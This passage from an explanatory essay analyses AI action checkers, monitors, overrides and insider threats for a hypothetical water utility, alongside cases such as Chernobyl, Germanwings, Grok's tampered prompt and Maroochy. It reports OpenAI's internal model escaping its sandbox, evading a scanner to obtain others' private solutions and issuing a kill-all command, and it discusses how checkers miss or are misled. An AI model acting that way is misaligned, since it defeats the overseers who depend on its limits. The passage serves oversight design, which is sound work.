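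OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a similar checker. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, and blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the assistant went too far. The checker reviews only actions that leave the sandbox, a form of access scope that gives the assistant a restricted area in which to work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and so needed no review. The checker refused seven of the other 720, and only three ended with a question to the user.

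An outside test of auto mode produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason was that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

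Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their figures and Anthropic's to the choice of tasks and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Still, control room operators also give vague instructions. An operator who types "sort out the low pressure in the east district", for example, has not told the assistant which pumps it may stop.

### The checker at the utility

Nobody has shown that error rates from programming hold in a water plant. Purely as an illustration, this is what they would mean for the utility's 10,000 commands a month, of which 10 are dangerous:

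| Source of the error rates | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands caught | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick filter alone | 849 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |
| OpenAI's checker | 90 | 9.0 | 9% |
| Auto mode on the tasks of Ji and colleagues | 3,187 | 3.0 | 0.1% |

With both stages of auto mode, each of the 40 staff would face about one wrong block a month. The warning software in the earlier example gave each of them about 13 warnings, nearly all false. The slower review provides most of this benefit, but it also results in one more missed command a month.

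But about 1.7 dangerous commands would still run every month, or about 20 a year, so the checker could supplement the dose cap and the interlocks but couldn't replace them.

Wrongly blocking a command can also do more damage in a plant than in programming, where Claude usually just has to try again. A command to return to 1.5 milligrams per litre should therefore skip this check, as it skips the utility's other locks.

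### Whose wishes the checker enforces

Anthropic designed the checker in auto mode to protect users when Claude does more than they wanted, misjudges how much a command will affect, is hijacked by hidden instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. In one case from the company's records, a user asked Claude to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster. Claude chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.

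The classifier compares each command with the user's wishes, so a clear instruction is usually enough for it to allow a command. According to Anthropic, a general request to clean up a project does not authorize a destructive command, but the classifier allows the command if the user's message specifically describes it, even when an ordinary blocking rule applies. OpenAI's checker also approves risky actions that the user explicitly requests. If auto mode blocks a command, the user can retry it with manual approval.

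Anthropic also tested a version that judged the commands without reading the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous commands than any other version, but Anthropic rejected it because it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. That decision makes sense for developers working on their own projects, but the rejected version might be the better starting point for a control room, where the public bears the harm.

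At the utility, a checker like auto mode would probably block a dose of 15 if the operator had asked the assistant to raise the dose a little. If the operator had typed "set the dose to 15", the checker would probably allow the command, whether the operator had left out a decimal point, been misled by a sensor or wanted to poison the town. A simple notice would do more to catch the missing decimal point.

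By the earlier formula for approvers, the yearly risk from 40 people would fall from 18% to about 3.3% if the checker passed 17% of harmful requests. But if it passed nearly all requests that a user had spelled out, the risk from determined operators would hardly change.

Anthropic's evidence from everyday use also concerns the assistant's errors. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out harm that users explicitly asked for, which is the kind a determined operator would cause.

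### Rules that users cannot waive

Some of auto mode's rules apply whatever the user says. Anthropic calls these hard denies, as opposed to soft denies, which the user can clear with an explicit request. The built-in hard deny covers sending private data or secrets outside the user's environment, and organizations can add others.

Whether a hard deny is a hard control depends on who can edit it. Users can replace the built-in rule in their personal settings, but they can't remove rules that an administrator has set centrally. Even an administrator's rule limits only the classifier. Anthropic says users can still carry out a blocked action by switching out of auto mode or running the command themselves.

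Administrators can also set fixed deny rules, which block a command in every mode before it reaches the classifier. These rules still don't apply to a person working outside the tool. At the utility, the command would fail when run by hand only if the operator's own account or the dosing controller also had a limit of 3 milligrams per litre.

The classifier also has to recognize when a hard deny applies. Administrators write the rules as ordinary sentences, which the model can misinterpret. A numerical limit in the dosing controller is more reliable if engineers can express the rule as a number. A sentence is more useful for a rule like "do nothing that would leave a hospital without water", which covers combinations of commands that nobody has listed.

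Auto mode also acts on restrictions that a user states in conversation. If it had been checking the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, a separate model would have had his code freeze instruction in its input when the agent tried the deletion. But Anthropic warns that the tool can lose such a restriction when it shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

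### Pausing a session and letting the user resume it

Checking commands one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as the 68 small increases that take the dose from 1.5 to 15. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an AI model that the company used internally for work lasting hours or days.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the instructions in a public benchmark were to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way around the scanner.

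OpenAI paused access to the model, built tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

The published evidence for the monitor is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, but it gives no rates. It judged all the actions they missed to be minor, though a stricter judge might have called two of them near misses. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. In the other, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on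 that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. That claim covers only the redeployed model. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a cybersecurity test.

The pause is useful when a researcher's AI system has gone wrong, because it alerts the researcher, who wants to fix the problem. It is only a soft control on a researcher who wants the forbidden result, since that researcher can resume the session. Control Room, by contrast, lets other staff order a stop.

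The utility could make the pause a hard control by sending the alert to a second shift leader and letting only that person resume the work. At auto mode's error rates, the second shift leader would review about 48 commands a month, eight of them dangerous, which should cause much less approval fatigue than reviewing 10,000. The utility would have to instruct the checker to judge how harmful a command is, whether or not the operator asked for it, because otherwise the second shift leader would never receive dangerous commands that the operator issued deliberately.

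### The need for many people

Large harmful actions have often required many people, any of whom could refuse. Without an AI assistant, an operator who wanted to poison a town's water might need a colleague to ignore the alarms and a laboratory worker to falsify the water tests. If an assistant can set doses, silence alarms and edit stored readings, the operator can poison the water without their help.

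Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI systems reduce the number of people to two, that chance rises to 81%. Real organizers choose people who are likely to agree, and people often obey because others do, so the chance that all 20 comply is usually higher than 12%. But organizers who need fewer people can choose them more carefully.

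*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this argument to political power. People who seize power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do much of that work instead. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, AI systems built with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The researchers recommend that developers and governments prohibit AI systems from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and give several institutions oversight of their use.

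Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants the model to behave and makes a similar argument. It says Claude should consider itself one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to assist attacks on critical infrastructure, including water systems.

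The assistant's refusal would therefore cover a gap in auto mode, whose classifier usually allows explicit requests. But the refusal depends on training, so it is less certain than a limit in the dosing controller. The absolute prohibitions are for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it would be helping with an attack or thinks it quite likely. A saboteur could invent a contamination emergency to make a dose of 15 seem necessary to protect people.

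There are good reasons to object to an assistant that refuses its legitimate operator, starting with the chance that the assistant is wrong. In a real contamination, the utility's chemist may have test results and legal authority that the assistant doesn't know about, and a refusal could lead to deaths. The utility also answers to a regulator and the public for its decisions, while the company that trained the assistant may answer to neither. If thousands of plants use the same model, one flaw in its training could cause the same wrong refusal at all of them.

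Copies of one model are also a poor replacement for independent people. They have the same training, so a story that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. Someone who can choose a different model may find one that complies, just as an operator can look for a more agreeable approver.

The constitution's limits on how Claude may resist address part of the objection. Claude can decline openly, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or prevent people from shutting it down. After a refusal, the chemist could still set the dose from an ordinary console, if the utility still has one and the staff still know how to use it. The refusal is therefore a soft control on anyone with their own access to the equipment. The utility could strengthen it by sending refused requests to a second authorized person, who could approve a mistakenly refused request after a short delay but whom a saboteur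 would have to convince.

### Government advice and the measured results

In their voluntary guidance of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, are more cautious than the programming companies. The agencies warn against letting language models make decisions about physical safety in industrial plants, because these models can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that false alarms from AI systems can distract operators and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand.

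The measured results mostly support this caution. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, requires even its lowest grade of rarely used protection to fail in fewer than one in ten cases. Miss rates of 17% and 11% exceed this limit. The 7% rate from the Apollo tests meets it, but that rate comes from synthetic attacks on a programming tool, and the standard also requires evidence about how a system was designed and how it fails. Anthropic itself writes that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

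Some of the best results also need outside confirmation. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack AI models, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the checker, so the result shows little about what the checker added. The attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, a much narrower test than 720 different attacks. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers did find ways to mislead OpenAI's checker into approving commands.

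The agencies prefer to keep a person in the loop, but human reviewers can do worse than the checker, as the paid testers did. People do better when a prompt gives them more information. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one organized around consequences. Most of the improvement came from the additional information. Arranging the same facts by consequence instead of by time lowered unsafe approvals by about another eight percentage points, which could be due to chance. Participants also refused more of the legitimate requests, 14% instead of 8%.

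This gives the utility some reason to show its approvers the "30,000 homes" message, along with the facts behind it. If a checker missed 17% of dangerous commands and an approver passed 24% of those, only about 4% would get past both. That calculation assumes that people and the checker tend to miss different commands. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the commands that got past the software were especially likely to get past people too.

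The agencies' advice is compatible with a checker that can hold a command but can't approve one on its own. If the utility keeps its dose cap, interlocks and human approvals, such a checker can stop some dangerous commands that would otherwise run, and the plant is no less safe than before if the checker misses one. The benefit disappears if approvers stop reading commands because they assume the software has already checked them.

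The utility also needs a plan for when the checker fails. Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier can't reach a decision, which is reasonable for a programming task. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell plant owners to make sure they can bypass a failed AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. Water staff would need that bypass during an emergency, but an operator determined to get around the checker could use it too.

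## Emergency overrides and routine bypassing

An override is a deliberate, permitted bypass of a control. Almost every lock in a plant needs one, most often for maintenance. For example, when a technician removes a water utility's flow meter to replace it, the reading drops to zero and the interlock stops the dosing pump, but water still flows to customers, now without disinfectant. The technician has to be able to bypass the interlock for an hour or so. During that time, someone has to do the interlock's job, such as by reading a second meter every few minutes.

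Locks can also block an action that would save lives, such as raising the dose above the cap when sewage gets into the supply.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured both the benefit and the harm of a strict lock. Starting in August 2006, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested an alert about prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause bleeding. Of the 1,981 clinicians in the trial, one group saw a warning they could easily dismiss, and the other faced what the researchers called a nearly hard stop. Clinicians in the second group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than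 good*.

Clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 near-hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 ordinary warnings (13.5%). But four patients in the near-hard-stop group got urgently needed drugs late. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board ended the trial after six months.

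Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people".

If the near-hard stop had worked only as well as the ordinary warning, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. The stop therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed four treatments, or one for every 21 decisions changed. The main result counted orders, not bleeds, so it doesn't show whether the 85 changes prevented more harm than the four delays caused. The delays happened even though clinicians could bypass the stop with a phone call. An override does little good if people can't use it quickly or don't think of it under pressure.

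The IEC 62443 series of security standards includes provisions meant to prevent this kind of delay. It requires control systems to support dual approval, meaning approval by two people, only at the highest of its four security levels and only for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. Even then, it advises against dual approval when staff must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, such as during an emergency shutdown. It also warns against letting failed password attempts or inactivity lock operators out of a control-room console in an emergency. At the two highest levels, a supervisor must be able to lift an operator's usual limits for a set time or sequence of events.

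This advice is easy to follow for a shutdown or a return to 1.5 milligrams per litre, both of which the utility already lets anyone on shift do alone. It is harder to follow for raising the dose, because a saboteur would send the same command that saves lives during a contamination.

### An emergency override, step by step

Suppose a laboratory result at two in the morning shows sewage in the north plant's supply. The shift leader wants a dose of 4 milligrams per litre, above the cap of 3.

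The utility first has to decide who may invoke the override. It could authorize two people on every shift, so that the override is still available if one is absent. The AI assistant could remind them that the override exists but should not be allowed to invoke it. The software asks the shift leader for their password again, in case someone else has sat down at an open screen. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian thesis on access to electronic patient records, lists re-entering the password among the usual safeguards on emergency access, along with a written reason, a time limit and a limit on how much of the record opens.

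Next, the shift leader records a reason that somebody else can check. For example, a reviewer can compare "sewage in sample 4417" with the laboratory's records, but can't do anything with "emergency" alone. The shift leader should write the reason personally, because if the AI assistant fills in a plausible one, the reviewer learns nothing about what the shift leader knew.

The software then raises the cap without waiting for consent and immediately phones the chemist on call, the duty manager and the other control desk. Since the water takes about two hours to reach most homes, any of them has time to question the dose and lower it. At least one of them should be someone outside the control room, who is less likely to share the shift leader's information and loyalties.

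The override should allow only what the emergency requires. In this case it raises the cap only at the north plant, and only to 5 milligrams per litre, the World Health Organization's guideline value for chlorine in drinking water. Anything higher still needs a second person's approval, so an operator who invents an emergency gains little power to harm anyone. The emergency function in the Norwegian hospitals' record system is much broader and generally opens all of a patient's medical data.

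After two hours the cap returns to 3 unless a second person extends the override. The software warns the control room 15 minutes beforehand, because a sudden drop in the dose during a real contamination could make people ill. The shift leader should not be able to extend the override alone. When Norwegian hospital staff gave themselves access to a record, the access lasted one day by default, but they could choose a longer period, so the expiry was a soft control.

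The next working day, an engineer who doesn't report to the shift leader compares the stated reason with the laboratory result. The engineer should also ask whether the cap itself is wrong. Norwegian health-sector guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, similarly tells organizations to document the justification for each emergency access and follow it up as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure that must be investigated.

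### Review afterwards and approval beforehand

This design relies on later review for doses up to 5 and requires prior approval for higher doses. Approval can prevent the harm, but it takes time and fails if nobody answers the phone. Review doesn't delay the operator in an emergency, but it comes too late to protect people who have already drunk the water.

Hospitals have good reason to review overrides afterward rather than block them. Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis, clinicians' need for information outweighs privacy. Overriding access controls on a patient record mainly lets someone read it, which can seriously harm privacy. But an override in a water plant can let someone set a wrong dose that injures thousands of people before anyone reviews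 it.

Reviewers who check only a sample of overrides can catch repeated misuse fairly well. If they check a share r of all overrides and recognize every misuse they see, the chance of catching someone who misuses the override k times is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r at 5%, a hospital employee who uses the override 20 times to look up neighbours has a 64% chance of being caught. Someone who does great harm by misusing it once has a 5% chance of being caught, and only after the harm has happened.

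Review can also deter people from using an override when they should. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of Norwegian health workers had at least once not read information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them. A shift leader who expects to be interrogated after every override might wait for a second laboratory result while people drink contaminated water. The utility should therefore accept honest but mistaken overrides and tell its staff so.

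### How exceptions become routine

Reviewers also need a log short enough to read. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. The system had two ways to bypass its access rules, one for emergencies and another, called actualization, for legitimate work that the rules did not provide for.

In a single month, staff at hospitals in central Norway used actualization more than 295,000 times and opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients this way. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so, averaging about 56 times each. Hystad reports only 67 uses of the emergency function in the same study. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that actualization was too common to count as an exception, and that the log was too large and the recorded reasons too uninformative for an audit. At five minutes per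 entry, reviewing one month's log would take about 150 full-time staff. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* used simulation and found that checking even a few per cent of such a log at a large hospital would be a very large job.

Norwegian hospitals later introduced a system that linked access more closely to decisions about a patient's treatment. Hystad obtained figures from one hospital trust for August and September 2013, after it had made the change. Staff used exceptions 33,577 times in those two months, for these stated reasons:

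| Stated reason | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Request from a public body, a legal body or an insurer | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| Other | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of these exceptions are for ordinary office work. Secretaries averaged about 20 each over the two months, and senior physicians fewer than eight. The stated reasons may not be accurate, since staff in Hystad's study complained that the list of reasons often lacked their real one. At another Norwegian hospital, a third of the most frequent users did not choose a reason consciously.

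Reviewing all 33,577 entries at five minutes each would take about 2,800 hours, but reviewing only the 180 emergencies would take 15. This is a strong argument for keeping the emergency override separate from routine exceptions, because if staff used one button for both, reviewers would have to search every entry to find the 180 that matter most.

Software can help sort the rest. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored 7.3 million record lookups for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them especially high scores. The hospital passed 29 to managers. Hystad finds this number surprisingly low, because in two surveys, 13.6% and 17.6% of health workers admitted reading records without a professional reason. The surveys didn't cover the same period as the pilot, but the program may well have missed misuse that looked like ordinary work.

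When people repeatedly need exceptions to a rule, the better solution is to change the rule. Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the more informative reasons in the log to design rules that cover the needs they describe. Hystad's trust also gave some staff wider standing access than it had planned, partly because they found the exceptions burdensome. Wider access also reduces the number of exceptions, but it does so by weakening the limit, so a shorter log doesn't prove that the rules have improved.

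### Machine guards

Factory workers bypass physical locks as well. Many machines have an interlock that stops the moving parts when someone opens the guard. In 2006, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers (HVBG) published a survey estimating that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, temporarily or permanently. The estimate comes from a questionnaire, not a count of machines, so the true share could be quite different.

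People gave mostly practical reasons for bypassing guards. The guard slowed production, blocked their view of the work, or made it awkward to set up the machine and clear faults. Some machines had no permitted way to do these routine jobs with the guard open.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, designers should consider what would motivate someone to defeat an interlock and remove that motive where they can. For example, a machine can have a set-up mode in which it runs slowly with the guard open, and only while the worker holds down a control. This limited override gives the worker much less reason to disable the guard for the whole shift.

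### Chernobyl

At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, staff disabled protections to complete a test. They wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the reactor's pumps until the diesel generators started. On the afternoon of 25 April 1986, they isolated the emergency core cooling system. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by many hours, but staff left the cooling system isolated. They also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, so they could repeat the test if necessary. The reactor exploded early the next morning, about 11 hours after they isolated the cooling system.

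The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first reported on the accident in 1986. It relied on Soviet accounts and mostly blamed operators who had broken the rules. Its revised report, INSAG-7 (1992), withdrew much of that criticism. The plant's rules had allowed staff to isolate the cooling system with the chief engineer's approval, and the group found that isolating it did not contribute to the explosion. The rules had also allowed staff to block the turbine signal under those conditions.

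INSAG-7 put much more weight on the reactor's design. At low power, more steam in the core strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could also increase the reaction for the first few seconds. Tests at another plant had revealed the rod problem in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The blocked signal therefore probably would not have saved the reactor, since it would have triggered the same dangerous shutdown.

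INSAG-7 criticized the Chernobyl operators for running the reactor with fewer control rods in the core than the rules required and for going ahead with the test at a much lower power than planned. The rules, however, did not make clear how dangerous it was to run with too few rods. The report also treated the long isolation of the emergency cooling system as a sign of a poor attitude to safety throughout the plant.

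The staff had permission for some of the overrides that the first report condemned, so stricter locks and harsher punishment for disobedience would address only part of the problem. A second signature adds little if the person signing is also unaware of the danger. The isolation had no expiry, so it continued through an unplanned delay. After the accident, engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type, shortened the time for an emergency shutdown from 18 seconds to 12, and restricted access to the emergency protection systems.

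### Strict locks that people keep open

If a utility allows no override, staff who can't do their work with a lock closed will tend to find a way to leave it open. The lock then no longer stops harmful commands, which is the reason a utility might rule out overrides.

In the earlier example with 40 people, a strict lock that lets through 10% of harmful requests reduces the yearly risk of a disaster from 18% to 2%. If the lock gets in the way so often that staff keep it open a third of the time, the risk rises to about 8%. A looser lock with an official override might let through 20% of harmful requests, but if it always stays closed between overrides, the risk is about 4%. With these figures, the looser lock is safer if staff would keep the strict one open more than about 11% of the time.

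That calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at random times. A determined operator can wait until the lock is open, so a lock that is open even 11% of the time may not stop that person at all. An official override that immediately alerts people outside the control room is harder to exploit unnoticed. But if staff use it every day, the people it alerts will stop responding, just as operators stop reading frequent warnings.

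The utility should record how often staff use the override and inspect the plant for locks left open. If overrides rise from two a year to two a week, the utility should first check whether the cap still suits the water. The inspections matter because very few overrides can mean either that staff rarely need one or that they have found an easier way around the lock.

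## What happened when people were determined to act

Most people who bypass a lock just want to finish their work, but some want to do what the lock is meant to prevent. Official reports and company statements describe four such people, at a social network, an airline, an AI company and a sewerage utility. No control stopped any of them in time, but attempts that a control did stop are much harder to find.

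### Twitter, 2017

On 2 November 2017, a customer support worker at Twitter deactivated President Donald Trump's personal account. The worker appears to have had valid authority, because deactivating accounts was part of the support team's work. The Register (2017) called it staggering that a support-level worker's rights extended to an account with 41 million followers. Any extra protection Twitter gave such accounts did not stop the command.

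Anyone who opened the president's page could see that the account was gone. According to NPR (2017), it disappeared shortly before 7 p.m. Eastern time and was working again by 7:03. Twitter put the outage at 11 minutes. The outage was short because Twitter could reverse the command. The company kept a deactivated account's data for 30 days before deleting it, so the worker had only hidden the account.

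NDTV's *Twitter Says Donald Trump's Account Deactivated by Departing Employee* quotes Twitter's first statement, which blamed "human error" and called the deactivation of Trump's account inadvertent. Two hours later, the company wrote that a customer support employee had done it on their last day. A former contractor later told TechCrunch that he was responsible but had never expected the account to go down.

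Twitter announced new safeguards the next day but said it could not share all the details, Fox 25 Boston reported. In July 2020, intruders used Twitter's internal tools to take over dozens of well-known accounts, but not Trump's. The New York Times reported that his account had extra protection because of earlier incidents. The new safeguards may have worked, or the intruders may never have tried his account.

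An employer can remove dangerous access rights when someone resigns, so that nobody still has them on their last day. The water utility should do this too, although someone who plans ahead can do harm before resigning.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016).

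The co-pilot held a valid licence, and the rules allowed one pilot to be alone at the controls while the other took a short break. Three safeguards were supposed to protect the passengers. The first was a medical system that relied on pilots to report their own illness. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. BEA thinks he probably feared losing his right to fly. The other two safeguards were the second pilot, who had left the cockpit, and the cockpit door.

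After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Pilots inside could keep the door locked, and on this flight the pilot inside used it to keep the captain out. BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

The descent lasted about ten minutes. An air traffic controller questioned it after roughly three minutes, and less than a minute later someone asked to be let into the cockpit. So with more than six minutes left, people inside and outside the aircraft knew something was wrong, but none of them could take control.

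The accident also exposed regulators' assumption that a second pilot can take over. That assumption underlies aviation medicine's "1% rule", which lets a pilot fly with up to about a 1% yearly chance of sudden incapacity. BEA argues that this reasoning fails when a mental disorder leads a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, because the second pilot may be absent or unable to stop them. It suggests a target of 0.01% for such disorders but doubts that doctors could reach it.

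Three days after the accident, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit throughout a flight. If one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually take their place. BEA thought the attendant could open the door, and that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's state of mind. But it also pointed to flights in 1982 and 1994 on which a captain deliberately crashed the aircraft despite the efforts or presence of a co-pilot.

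Those flights show the difference between requiring two people to be present and requiring both to approve an action. A launch officer's key does nothing without a colleague's key, but either pilot can control an aircraft alone. The second person in the cockpit has to notice the act and reverse it, often within seconds.

EASA soon relaxed the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. It surveyed the industry (*Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”*, 2016), and that July it allowed airlines to decide for themselves after assessing the risks. Australia's regulator also left the choice to airlines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. SWISS, which belongs to the same group as Germanwings, announced in a statement reproduced by 50SkyShades that it would drop the rule. Unions representing German pilots and flight attendants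 had already suggested abolishing it, but a task force of German airlines and authorities considered that it made flying safer.

In May 2026, EASA reversed its position again. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends keeping two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, but allows airlines to use another method if they can show it is equally safe. The agency's main reason is illness, and it cites cases in which a pilot became incapacitated while alone, leaving nobody to monitor the flight. It adds that airlines with the two-person policy have not met new dangers large enough to outweigh the benefit. Airlines first adopted the rule because of a deliberate act, but EASA now recommends it mainly because of incapacitation, which a second person guards against much more dependably.

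### Grok, 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an AI model receives along with each user's message. Grok then began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI has not published who made the change or what rights that person had. It did have a control, a review of every proposed change to the prompt, which amounts to two-person approval. VentureBeat quotes the company's admission that someone "circumvented" this process. The live prompt could evidently change without a review, so the control was at least partly a matter of procedure.

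X users noticed Grok's replies because they were public and obviously out of place. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had investigated and reversed the change by the evening of 15 May. The effect lasted less than two days. A subtler instruction, such as one that made Grok favor one political party slightly, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

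xAI announced three measures. It began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, it promised checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and, as Cheddar reported, it set up a round-the-clock team to respond to incidents. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved.

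Of the three measures, only the added checks could prevent a repeat. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders find a bad instruction only if the published text is the one in use, and someone who can edit the live prompt without a review could presumably leave the GitHub copy unchanged. The monitoring team can shorten an incident once it has started.

xAI had already had a warning. Newsday points out that the company had blamed its staff for Grok's behaviour before. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, so that Grok ignored sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed that change too, but three months later its review was still possible to avoid. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, which xAI blamed on an update that had activated old code. A lock against unapproved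 changes gives no protection from a bad change that the company makes itself.

### Maroochy, 2000

In early 2000, Vitek Boden interfered for weeks with the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He had been the site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the system's controls, until he resigned in December 1999. The council then turned him down for a job. He had no authority to use the system, but he knew how it worked and had equipment belonging to his former employer that let him send commands to pumping stations without using the control room.

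Abrams and Weiss found in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that the utility had no cyber security policies, procedures or defences to stop the attacker. At first it also had no log of commands. Pumps stopped when they should have run, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Staff suspected a badly installed system or, according to Computerwoche, interference from a neighbouring one. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, but the faults continued.

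The contractor then began recording all radio traffic on the network. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults. An engineer blocked the false messages that day, but only briefly. The large spill came on 26 March, when about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. Boden continued until police stopped his car on 23 April, 38 days after engineers confirmed the intrusion.

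Accounts of the arrest differ. The overview by Abrams and Weiss describes a chance traffic stop, but their own summary of the court record states that Boden was already under surveillance. Computerwoche reports that private investigators hired by the utility told police where he was. The second and third accounts are consistent, and together they suggest that the utility's investigation contributed more to the arrest than the popular story of a lucky policeman implies.

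After the attack ended, the number of faults did not return to normal until October, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, cleaning and security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. A jury convicted Boden, and he received a two-year prison sentence. The appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence unchanged, according to the case history at Queensland Judgments, although some accounts state that he lost his appeal. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2003.

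The civil engineer who had been in charge of the system recommended that such systems record every command, use encryption and undergo security audits. These measures help, but people with inside knowledge remain a danger. In its 2016–17 review of the state's water systems, the Queensland Audit Office still listed trusted insiders with malicious intent among the threats.

### Attempts that failed

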